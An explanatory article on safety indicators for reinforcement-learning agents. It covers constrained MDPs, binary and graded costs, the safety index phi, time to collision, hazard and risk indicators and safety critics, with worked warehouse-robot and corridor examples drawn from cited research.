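# Safety indicators for reinforcement-learning agents: scoring states, combining the scores over time, and testing them

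## What does a safety indicator measure?

A safety indicator is a number that expresses how safe or dangerous an agent's situation is. The agent may be a robot, a driving program or any other system that acts on its surroundings. Researchers in reinforcement learning especially need such numbers. In this branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical signal of success, and changes its behaviour to get more of that signal. The signal normally measures progress on a task, so an agent can do well by that measure while endangering people nearby.

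### Reinforcement learning with a constraint

A reinforcement-learning agent might be a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse where people also work. At each time step, the *state* is the full situation of the robot and its surroundings, including the robot's position and speed, the layout of the shelves, and where each person is. The *observation* is the part of the state that the robot's sensors pick up, which may leave out somebody standing behind a shelf. The robot takes an *action*, such as turning or braking. It then receives a *reward*, perhaps one point for each parcel it delivers, and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. An *episode* is one run from start to end, and the *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

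The learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. The next reward alone would be a poor guide. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that serves as a flying base station for phone users. Hovering over a dense crowd earns the most at that moment, but a drone with a low battery may lose power there and fail its mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now and can earn more in the end. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, so that the return becomes

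r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Close to 1, distant rewards weigh almost as much as near ones.

Nothing so far protects the person behind the shelf. A designer could subtract points for near misses, but would have to guess how many parcels one near miss is worth. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead keeps a second number, the *cost*, separate from the reward and limits it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this as the standard approach when OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. By default, Safety Gym sets the cost at each step to 1 if the robot has done something forbidden and 0 otherwise.

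The formal model behind this approach is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The model consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward r, a cost c and a *cost budget* d. Without discounting, and for episodes of n steps, the problem is to choose the policy that

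maximises E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d.

E is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, which vary by chance. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost stays within the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget, and a policy that stays within every budget is *feasible*. A human designer picks the budgets.

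Altman showed that the best feasible policy may have to act partly at random. Suppose the robot has a short route past the packing tables, with a cost of 40 per run, and a slower route with no cost. If the budget is an average of 10 per run, the best mixture takes the short route on a quarter of the runs, because 0.25 × 40 = 10. Each of those runs has a cost four times the budget, so watching one wouldn't show that the policy stays within its budget on average.

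The average total is only one way to write the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven, including a cap on the cost at every step and a cap on the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. They say the average total is popular partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the return, so methods for one carry over to the other. That is a good reason for an algorithm designer to use the average total, but it gives the person at the packing table little reason to prefer it.

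### From a hazard to a score

Talk of an agent's "safety score" can hide four different things.

The *hazard* is a condition in the world that can lead to harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis in engineering, adds that a hazard must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, but need not do so every time. A chemical plant that releases toxic material is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the cloud away from the town. In the warehouse, the hazard is a robot too close to a person to avoid hitting them.

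The *constraint* is a written condition that states or episodes should satisfy. The *STPA Handbook* derives it by stating the opposite of the hazard, so "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft keep the minimum separation. For the robot, the constraint is to stay at least 1.0 m from people.

The *safety index* is a number for a single state, and a monitor has to compute it from observations. The robot's index could be the amount by which its measured distance falls short of 1.0 m, so a high value would mean danger. An *aggregate score* combines the index values of one or more whole episodes into one number.

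Each step in this chain can go wrong separately. Safety Gym has a documented gap between hazard and constraint. Its environments contain vases, small blocks that represent fragile objects. The first constrained level of the Goal task has one vase, and Ray and colleagues attach no penalty to hitting it. A policy could knock the vase about in every episode and still have a total cost of zero. At the next level of difficulty, the same collision does carry a cost, although the object it represents is just as fragile at both levels.

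The warehouse rule has a similar weakness because its fixed distance of 1.0 m doesn't depend on speed. A fast robot at 1.2 m may be more dangerous than a slow one at 0.9 m. Standards for robots that work alongside people include more factors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe protective distances that allow for motion, reaction and stopping times, people stepping into the robot's path, and measurement uncertainty.

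A safety index can differ from the constraint it is based on, as a candidate function in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) shows. The function was written for a simulated task with hazard zones and pillars. It takes radar readings r, each corresponding to a distance of 3 × (1 − r) metres, and returns 1, for unsafe, if any hazard reading reaches 0.90 (0.3 m) or any pillar reading reaches 0.85 (0.45 m). A comment in the code describes the pillar threshold as a small margin beyond contact, so the function marks some states as unsafe in which the robot touches no pillar. Even so, it marked only 2% of the stored samples. The researchers wanted a cautious index that would mark between 10% and 30%, so they sent the function back with feedback. The choice of thresholds therefore depended partly on how many samples they wanted the index to mark as unsafe.

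Understating danger is worse than overstating it. If the sensors miss the person behind the shelf, the robot's index reads zero even when that person is half a metre away. For some constraints, no index that scores single states can be accurate. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a set period must stay below a limit. The state at a single moment is not enough to identify a breach, so the paper labels stretches of trajectory as safe or unsafe.

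Even if the constraint is right and the index is accurate at every step, the aggregate score can mislead. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On a task in which a simple robot steers towards goals among hazards, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization had an average total cost of 19, which passes by the usual criterion. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average was 139, more than five times the budget, while the other nine tenths averaged about 6. The policies were also poor at the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, so the low average cost did not reflect reliable caution or skill. The result rests on three training runs, each with 100 test episodes. That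 is weak evidence for judging the algorithm, but it is enough to show that policies can stay within budget on average and still far exceed it in their worst episodes.

These gaps may lead to accidents that look the same but need different repairs, as *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. If the objective leaves out the hazard, a more accurate model will not help. If the objective is complete but the model underestimates the cost, adding more rules will not help. Even when both are right, the planner can apply the wrong kind of limit, such as a limit on the average when the requirement covers every single run.

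### What people use an index for

An index that serves one purpose well can fail at another. Researchers comparing finished policies need a like-for-like measurement over enough episodes. They can take their time because the episodes are over, and in a simulator they can read true distances that the robot never sensed. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) normally train each algorithm ten times with different random seeds, average the final policy's cost over 128 episodes and call the policy safe if the result is below 25. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds its cost budget below every agent that stays within it. They also recommend the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps, but concede that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

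An index used for training has to meet stricter requirements, because the algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. If the index can only be zero or one, a robot that backs off from 0.2 m to 0.9 m gets no credit. Some of the costs in CRAX avoid this problem by growing with the size of the breach. Errors in the index also do more damage in training than in a comparison. Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation favours actions with the best predicted outcomes. If the predictions understate the danger of a manoeuvre, the search is likely to find it, even if it would be rare in ordinary driving.

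A live warning has to come early enough for a person or backup system to act on it, and the monitor can use only the observations made so far. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that is still within its position limit but is moving too fast to stop before crossing it. An index based on position alone stays at zero until it is too late to brake. Wang and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the monitor raises a correct alarm after the agent has left the region where engineers had verified the backup plan. A later evaluation that scored this alarm as a detection would count it as a success.

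The last use of an indicator is deciding when a person should look at a recording. A reviewer with time for twenty recordings out of two thousand needs the worst ones ranked first, and hardly cares whether a score of 0.6 corresponds to any distance in metres. Each false alarm uses up one of the twenty viewings. A hazard that doesn't change the score is worse, because the recording never reaches the reviewer. Leveson (2026) gives an example from the process industries in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Companies there commonly treat leaks as an early sign of trouble, but she judges that leaks would not have revealed the rising risk before the major accidents of the past few decades.

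### Three short episodes

The warehouse robot needs exact numbers if it is to be of any use as an example. Its constraint is to stay 1.0 m from people. Its index at each step is the shortfall,

max(0, 1.0 − distance),

with the distance in metres. At 1.0 m or more the shortfall is 0, at 0.7 m it is 0.3, and contact scores 1.0. High means dangerous. Assume for now that the sensors are perfect, so that the measured distance is the true one. Each episode has ten steps, and three episodes produce the following values.

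| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Episode B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Episode C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In episode A, the robot stays 0.9 m from a person at every step, which is slightly too close. In episode B, it keeps its distance for nine steps and then touches a person. In episode C, it comes within 0.8 m five times and backs off after each approach. The index gives each step a score, and which episode ranks as safest depends on how the ten scores are combined into one.

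## How can a single state be scored from its constraints?

### From yes or no to a margin

The simplest score for a state is a *binary cost*, which is the default in Safety Gym. For the warehouse robot, it is 1 whenever a person is less than 1.0 m away and 0 otherwise. New methods still use such costs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraint as a function h that must not exceed zero and assign a cost of 1 wherever h is positive.

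The function h contains more information than the cost. For the robot, h could be

1.0 − distance,

which is a *signed margin*. High means dangerous. It equals the shortfall from the three episodes when the robot is too close, but it goes below zero when the robot keeps its distance, reaching −2.0 at a comfortable 3 m.

The binary cost has the same value at 0.9 m as at contact. The shortfall differs between those two distances but is the same at 1.05 m and 5 m. Only the signed margin differs across all four, so it is the only one of the three scores that can be used to warn of a breach before it happens.

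Whether a cost should be graded or binary also depends on the kind of constraint. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) uses both in one set of Safety Gym experiments. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive into, and their cost grows with the robot's depth inside the circle. The pillars are solid, and their cost is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. A binary cost seems sensible for a simulated pillar, although a designer who cared about damage would want to know how hard the robot hit it.

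### Several constraints in one score

If the robot must also stay below 1.5 m/s, one margin is in metres and the other in metres per second. Comparing them requires a common scale.

Choosing a scale for the margins is a judgement about harm, which arithmetic can't supply. The obvious choice is to divide each margin by its limit. If the limits are 1 m and 1.5 m/s, a robot that is 0.7 m from a person and moving at 1.8 m/s has a distance margin of 0.3 and a speed margin of 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, so distance looks like the worse breach. But a designer could also let 0 stand for the limit and 1 for the worst value the robot can reach. If its top speed is 2.0 m/s, the speed margin becomes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 while the distance margin stays at 0.3, so speed looks twice as bad as distance in the same state.

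With the margins on one scale, the designer can take the largest (the worst case) or add them up with weights. A weighted sum of signed margins is risky. Let the robot creep along at 0.3 m/s, 0.8 m from a person, and divide each margin by its limit:

| | Margin | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (0.8 m, limit 1.0 m) | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Speed (0.3 m/s, limit 1.5 m/s) | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
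| Weighted sum | | | −0.3 |

The robot is breaking its distance rule, but its good speed margin outweighs the violation, so the sum is well below zero and the state counts as safe. Taking the worst score instead of the sum gives +0.2, which correctly marks the state as unsafe.

A weighted sum can still hide a breach after the weights are changed. With 0.9 on distance and 0.1 on speed, the same state scores +0.10, which reveals the breach. At 0.95 m, however, the score is 0.045 − 0.08 = −0.035, which hides it again. Any fixed weights will hide a small enough breach. A designer who wants a sum can replace negative margins with zero before adding, so that compliance with one rule cannot offset a breach of another. The total is then positive whenever the robot breaks any rule, but it no longer gives any warning beforehand.

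The worst case also has a weakness, because it ignores every margin except the largest. A robot 0.8 m from one person gets the same score as a robot 0.8 m from three. Zhao and colleagues take the worst case over all obstacles, and their safety proof assumes that at most one obstacle at a time is close enough to be critical. That assumption is reasonable in an open hall, but in an aisle with a person on either side, backing away from one may bring the robot closer to the other, and a single maximum does not show this conflict.

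### Why distance alone misleads

Every margin so far is computed as if the robot could stop instantly. Suppose it is 2 m from a person, closing at 4 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s every second. It needs 4² / (2 × 4) = 2 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully now, it will reach the person just as it stops. No action can now keep the robot outside the 1.0 m limit, but its distance margin is still −1.0, which counts as safe and is the same as for a robot parked 2 m away.

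Adding a speed limit helps only a little. A separate speed margin penalises a robot for driving quickly away from everyone, and it doesn't get stricter as a person comes nearer. The score needs to combine the distance to the person with the speed *towards* them.

Engineers who work on safe control have an index that does this. The approach goes back to a 2014 method by Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka, and Zhao and colleagues use it in this form:

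φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ

A positive score φ means the state is dangerous. Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance is changing. When the robot is closing in, ḋ is negative, so −k·ḋ raises the score. The constant k sets how much speed counts compared with distance. The exponent n sets how distance affects the score. At n = 1 every metre counts equally, and at n = 2 the score falls faster and faster as the distance grows. The constant σ is an extra safety margin that makes φ turn positive a little earlier.

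Take σ = 0, n = 2, d_min = 1, k = 1 and a distance of 2 m. For a robot at rest,

φ = 0 + 1 − 4 − 0 = −3,

and for a robot closing at 4 m/s,

φ = 0 + 1 − 4 + 4 = +1.

Plain distance calls both states safe. The index separates them.

The index φ can also make the opposite error, scoring an unsafe state as safe. A robot that is 0.5 m from a person but retreating at 1 m/s has φ = 1 − 0.25 − 1 = −0.25, which counts as safe even though the robot is inside the forbidden distance. In Zhao and colleagues' proofs, the safe region therefore includes only states with both φ ≤ 0 and d ≥ d_min. A monitor that checked only φ would miss some violations of the minimum distance.

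### Choosing the parameters

In safe control, φ also restricts what the robot may do. If φ is above zero, the next action must lower it by at least a set amount or bring it to zero. If φ is at or below zero, the next action must keep it there. A robot that starts in the safe region and always follows this rule never leaves that region.

The rule can be followed only if such an action exists. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls an index valid if every state offers at least one action that satisfies the rule. An index based on distance alone usually fails because the robot controls its acceleration, so braking changes its speed first and its distance only later. At 4 m/s, a robot loses almost 0.4 m of that distance in the next tenth of a second whatever it does. To check this in Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues picked an unsafe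 state at random and computed the effect of the available actions. None of them lowered the distance-only score, but some lowered the score that included the speed term, and more did so as k increased.

How large k has to be follows from a short calculation. When the robot drives straight at a person with closing speed v, the shrinking distance pushes φ up at a rate of n·d^(n−1)·v. Braking with deceleration b pulls φ down at a rate of k·b. The braking has to win in every state where φ is zero or more. The hardest of these states is the one at top speed v_max and at the greatest distance that still counts as dangerous, where d^n = σ + d_min^n + k·v_max. Putting that distance into the comparison gives Zhao and colleagues' design rule:

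n·(σ + d_min^n + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ b / v_max

The index in the worked example performs poorly under this rule. For a robot with a top closing speed of 4 m/s, σ = 0 and d_min = 1 m, the rule gives the following.

| n | k | Braking the rule requires | Distance at which φ turns positive at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17.9 m/s² | 2.2 m |
| 2 | 4 | 8.2 m/s² | 4.1 m |
| 2 | 16 | 4.0 m/s² | 8.1 m |
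| 1 | 1 | 4.0 m/s² | 5.0 m |

The first row, the worked example, requires braking at nearly twice the acceleration of gravity, which is hard for a robot carrying parcels. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² must start braking 3 m from the person to stop 1 m short, so an alarm at 2.2 m comes too late.

In the second row, an alarm at 4.1 m leaves the robot enough room to stop, but the index still fails the rule because φ would keep rising for a while after the robot started braking. The rule requires that φ can fall at once, which is stricter than requiring that the robot can avoid the collision.

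The last two rows both suit a robot that brakes at 4 m/s², but the third makes it slow down for anybody within 8 m, and the fourth only for people within 5 m. The fourth is also the easiest to interpret. With n = 1, the rule simplifies to k ≥ v_max / b, so k must be at least the time in seconds that the robot needs to brake from top speed. The index then shows whether the robot would be too close k seconds from now if it kept its present speed.

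A larger k helps ensure that a safe action exists in every state, but Zhao and colleagues found that the return fell as k grew. They recommend the smallest k that leaves a safe action in every state. Their first rule assumes that the robot can react continuously, but real controllers act in steps. When those steps are noticeable, the margin σ has to exceed the distance that the robot can lose in a single step, which is 0.4 m at 4 m/s and ten steps per second.

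### Hand-made, distance-only and learned indices

The design rule requires knowing the robot's top speed and braking power. To avoid needing this knowledge, Ma and colleagues learn σ, n and k during training. As the policy learns, their program measures how much the policy's actions violate the rule for φ, averaged over the states it visits, and adjusts the three parameters to reduce that average. The program updates the policy eight times for each update of the index, so that the policy has time to adapt before the index changes again.

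They compared this synthesised index with a distance-only index and a hand-made one in six Safety Gym environments, using the same learning algorithm and five random seeds. The distance-only index had the worst safety record. The hand-made index did not eliminate violations in the environments with larger obstacles. Only the synthesised index reached zero violations in all six, though this reduced reward somewhat on the goal-reaching tasks.

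Ma and colleagues report those results as learning curves. Their exact figures come from their own simpler environment, modelled on Safety Gym, in which a robot drives to a goal past one circular hazard. They counted each of 100 simulated runs as a success if the robot stayed out of the hazard and never reached a state with no permitted action. They also included an index built with an earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' design rule.

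| Index | σ | n | k | Success | Entered the hazard | Reached a state with no permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hand-made | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Synthesised | 0.096 | 1.149 | 0.782 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Design rule | 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The robot never entered the hazard with either index, so the gap between 70% and 99% doesn't reflect collisions. In the 30 failed runs with the hand-made index, the index required something that the robot couldn't do. Such an index may work in an easy environment and fail in a harder one, which fits the results with larger obstacles.

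The hand-made index and the design-rule index differ only in the safety margin σ, and the hand-made one, with the larger margin, did worse. A designer who increases σ for extra safety makes φ positive in more states, and in some of them the robot can't lower it. The design rule also did slightly better than learning, so there is no reason in these results to prefer learning where the rule applies. Learning is useful because it works even when nobody knows the robot's dynamics.

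Zhao and colleagues used their index as a safeguard around an ordinary learning algorithm. When the algorithm proposes an action that breaks the rule for φ, the safeguard searches for a permitted action close to it. The total cost was zero in each of eight Safety Gym environments. Constrained Policy Optimization, with a cost budget of zero, still incurred 23% to 105% of the cost of an unconstrained algorithm. The safeguard's return was 73% to 108% of that unconstrained algorithm's. These results are impressive, but the safeguard tried out candidate actions in the simulator itself and then rewound to the previous state, which no warehouse robot can do.

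### Time to collision

Road-traffic researchers combine distance and speed in another way. The *time to collision* is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. This is how long they have until they touch if neither changes speed, so a lower value means more danger. The robot at 2 m, closing at 4 m/s, has half a second. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) uses language models to write 300,000 driving scenarios and runs them in a simulator. It computes the lowest time to collision in each run, among other measures, before labelling the run with an outcome such as "unsafe".

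Time to collision is popular because it needs no tuning and seconds are easy to understand, though this doesn't show that it tracks real crashes. It misses the danger of following closely at equal speeds. If two cars drive along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 5 m apart, their closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, just as it would be if they were 200 m apart. If the car in front then brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver behind takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by 3 m during that second and the closing speed reaches 6 m/s. Even if the second driver then brakes just as hard, the remaining 2 m are gone in a third of a second, so the cars collide about 1.3 seconds after the time to collision was infinite.

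AgentDrive partly covers this gap by also recording the headway, the distance to the vehicle in front. The index φ already includes a distance test, since it reduces to σ + d_min^n − d^n when ḋ is zero. This test helps only if d_min suits the road; with the warehouse value of 1 m, the two cars also count as safe under φ. Neither score accounts for what the driver in front might do next, which requires a prediction such as a probability of failure.

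### Scoring the neighbourhood of a state

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) argue that a binary cost gives the agent too little information. A cost of 1 marks one state as bad but gives no information about the states around it, so the agent has to enter many similar states before it learns to avoid them. Their *violation metric* grades the surrounding states instead.

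The designer first writes a few rules that link situations to forbidden actions, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". When the agent enters a situation that a rule covers, the program draws random states from the whole range of that situation, with the goal in different places and obstacles at different distances to the sides. The score is the share of these states in which the current policy would choose the forbidden action, so a higher score means more danger. If the agent has an accident, the program adds a rule that forbids the same action in a small region around the state where it happened.

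Formal verification software can compute this share with a mathematical guarantee, but it took 2 minutes and 37 seconds on average, which is far too slow to use during training. Estimating the share from 100 random samples took about 0.05 seconds and gave an average of 76.0%, compared with the verified 76.5%.

The main experiments used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to navigate to goals without a map. Marchesini and colleagues trained one version with a penalty for the binary cost and another with a penalty for the violation metric. They tested both, along with a version that had no penalty and one that had a constraint on the total cost, in an environment not used for training.

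| Training | Goals reached | Collision cost | Violation metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Penalty for binary cost | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Penalty for violation metric | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Constraint on total cost | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

With the violation penalty, the robot had 30% less collision cost and reached more goals than with the binary penalty. The collision column deserves more weight than the last column, which reports the violation metric, because a policy trained to lower that metric should do well on it. The comparison is a little unfair to the binary cost because the violation metric included hand-written knowledge about obstacles and directions that the binary cost lacked. Part of the gain may come from that knowledge.

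The metric scores a state together with a policy. A robot facing a wall scores 0% if its policy would turn away in every sampled state and 100% if it would always drive on. This dependence on the policy is useful in training, but it makes the metric a poor measure of how dangerous a state is regardless of the policy.

### The case for the binary cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose a binary cost in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, which compares algorithms on six tasks, including a four-legged robot with a speed limit, a robot arm that must not knock over the wrong cube, and a car in traffic. A graded cost would have needed a separate design for each task. They argue that such designs depend too heavily on task-specific knowledge and are sometimes intractable for complex tasks, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 can be used across tasks.

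The results suggest that a good algorithm can greatly reduce violations even when the cost of each step is only zero or one. On the speed-limit task, an algorithm with no constraint broke the limit on 95% of steps, while the method that Zhang and colleagues propose broke it on 0.6%. On the driving task, the share of steps with a violation fell from 3.8% to 0.85%. The method learns to estimate future costs from the zeros and ones, which gives it a graded score from a cost with only two values.

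This argument is strongest for comparisons between algorithms, where a hand-made score could accidentally favour one. The parameters in φ show how much can depend on one such choice. The argument is weaker for training outside a simulator, because the agent learns from states scored 1, and on a warehouse floor each of those means a robot came too close to somebody.

### What the sensors miss

Every formula in this section assumes the distance is known, but a working robot has only its observation. Ma and colleagues point out that φ needs speed as well as position, and that an observation without speed can't fully describe the danger. Safety Gym's robots have the sensors for both. A cheaper robot might estimate speed from two successive distance readings, which magnifies small errors in the very term that makes φ better than plain distance. If each reading can be off by 5 cm and the readings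 are 0.1 seconds apart, the estimated speed can be off by up to 1 m/s. In the worked example, that is enough to move φ from +1 to 0, while a 5 cm error in the distance moves it by only about 0.2.

The theory mostly leaves observation noise aside. In *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) extend the safety index φ to any quantity d that falls as a system becomes less safe, and they allow for errors in the robot's learned model of its own motion. But they assume noise-free observations and suggest handling noise in practice with noise-reduction methods.

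Noise reduction can't restore an obstacle that the sensors never registered, so the person behind the shelf is left out of the worst case. The TurtleBot3 in the violation experiments had 11 laser beams. If 11 beams cover a half-circle evenly, neighbouring beams are 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a person's leg fits between them. A cautious designer can assume that somebody is standing in every space the sensors don't cover, but the robot then slows down at the end of every shelf.

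## How can a state's score include what may happen next?

Margins and times to collision are based on a simple guess about the next few seconds, such as that the robot brakes as planned, the person stands still, or both cars keep their speed. In practice several things can happen, some more likely than others, and many depend on what the agent does. A score can account for these possibilities if it is a forecast. The forecast needs a horizon, which is how far ahead it extends, and an assumption about how the agent will behave.

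### The chance of failing within a few steps

Suppose a robot moves along a long corridor of numbered cells. Cell 0 is a stairwell, and if the robot enters it, the robot falls and the episode ends. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right with equal probability. A cell's score is the probability that the robot falls within the next l steps, so a high score means danger.

Write h_l(i) for this probability at cell i. Cell 0 always has the value 1. With no steps left, every other cell has the value 0. Each extra step then averages over the two neighbouring cells:

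h_{l+1}(i) = ½·h_l(i − 1) + ½·h_l(i + 1)

With l = 3, a robot in cell 1 falls at once with probability 0.5. It can also step right and then left twice, which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so cell 1 scores 0.625. From cell 2, the robot has to step left twice in a row, so the score is 0.25. From cell 3, it has to step left three times, so the score is 0.125. The robot cannot reach the stairs from cell 4 in three steps, so cell 4 scores zero.

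The scores change a good deal with the horizon.

| Horizon | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l = 3 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| l = 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| l = 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With a horizon of l = 3, cell 4 looks as safe as cell 400. With l = 100, the first four cells all look bad and their scores differ less. As l grows further, every score approaches 1, because a robot that wanders at random along the corridor eventually reaches the stairs. A sensible l depends on how long the response takes. If a supervisor needs two seconds to press the stop button, the horizon has to be longer than two seconds.

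The scores also change with the policy. If the robot steps right, away from the stairs, with probability 0.8, then cells 1, 2 and 3 score 0.232, 0.04 and 0.008 at l = 3. If it steps left with probability 0.8, they score 0.928, 0.64 and 0.512. Cell 3 is farther from the stairs than cell 1, but its score under the second policy is more than twice cell 1's score under the first.

### The Hazard and Risk Indicators

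Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, built two indices from this kind of forecast. The *Hazard Indicator* of a state adds up the probabilities of reaching each failure state within l steps. The *Risk Indicator* first multiplies each probability by the cost of that failure:

Hazard = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_M

Risk = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c_M·h_M

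Here M is the number of failure states, h_k is the probability of reaching the k-th one, and c_k is its cost. A high value of either indicator means the state is dangerous. With the Risk Indicator, a small chance of falling downstairs can outweigh a large chance of scratching a shelf.

The paper's main tests use a grid of 10 by 6 cells with l = 3. In the first test, a robot moves up, down, left or right with equal probability, and one cell is a failure state. From the cell directly below it, the robot can fail at once by moving up, with probability 0.25. Five three-move routes, such as left, right, up, each add 1/64, which brings the total to 0.328. The same calculation gives 0.125 for a cell that touches the failure state only at a corner.

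In another test, the robot moves up with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. The cell below the failure state then scores 0.777 and the cell above it only 0.111, although a distance margin would give both the same score.

Fiorino and colleagues used the indices to guide training. The agent explored freely until the score passed a threshold, after which a guided mode steered it towards safer states. The threshold sets how close the agent may come to a failure state. In the single-failure grid they set it at 0.12 or 0.33. The lower value is just under the score of the cells that touch the failure state at a corner, so it keeps the agent away from all eight neighbours. The higher value almost equals the score of the four cells that share a side with the failure state.

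They also simulated a nuclear medicine department, where an agent guides a patient from room to room with phone messages. Visiting the rooms in the wrong order can expose people to radiation. With l = 1, a threshold of 0.33 prevented every failure during training, while a threshold of 0.50 only made failures rarer. The agent still learned the same best policy as it did without the index.

These results support using the Hazard Indicator to block off states during training. It predicts what a trained agent will do less well, because the experiments compute it for fixed, mostly equal action probabilities, and it doesn't change as the agent learns. A robot that has learned never to step towards the failure cell would still score 0.328 when next to it.

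Fiorino and colleagues found that very large values of l weaken the indicator, and they recommend values that keep the focus close to the failure states. They give no figures for this, but one reason is that the scores bunch together near the top, as they do in the corridor at l = 100.

The Hazard Indicator is a probability if a failure ends the episode, as in the grid tests, because a robot can then reach only one failure state per run and the sum cannot exceed 1. If the robot can carry on after a failure, the sum can exceed 1. For example, a robot certain to knock over a vase on its next step and hit a pillar on the one after would score 2, the expected number of different failure states it reaches. The paper's formula doesn't quite cover this case, because it uses the probability of being in a failure state after exactly l steps, while the text describes reaching it within at most l steps.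 The two agree only when failure is permanent. The Risk Indicator can exceed 1 whether or not a failure ends the episode, since its costs can be any size.

Computing either index requires a list of all the states, the probabilities of moving between them, and an agent whose state is fully visible. These requirements are realistic for a hospital model with fourteen states, but hardly for a walking robot with cameras.

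### Safety critics

A *safety critic* learns the forecast from experience, usually with a neural network. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train one that takes a state s and an action a and estimates future failure, assuming that the agent takes a now and then follows its policy. High means dangerous. The estimate Q(s, a) should satisfy

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state,

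Q(s, a) = γ·E[Q(s′, a′)] otherwise,

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and γ is a discount factor. This is a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of one state through the value of the next. During training, the program moves its estimate for each state towards γ times its estimate for the state that followed. Word of a failure therefore travels backwards through the earlier states, one step at a time, and the program needs no model of the robot.

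At γ = 1 the correct answer would be the probability of ever failing. Below 1, a failure n steps away counts only γⁿ. The corridor with equal chances shows the effect:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Probability of ever failing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

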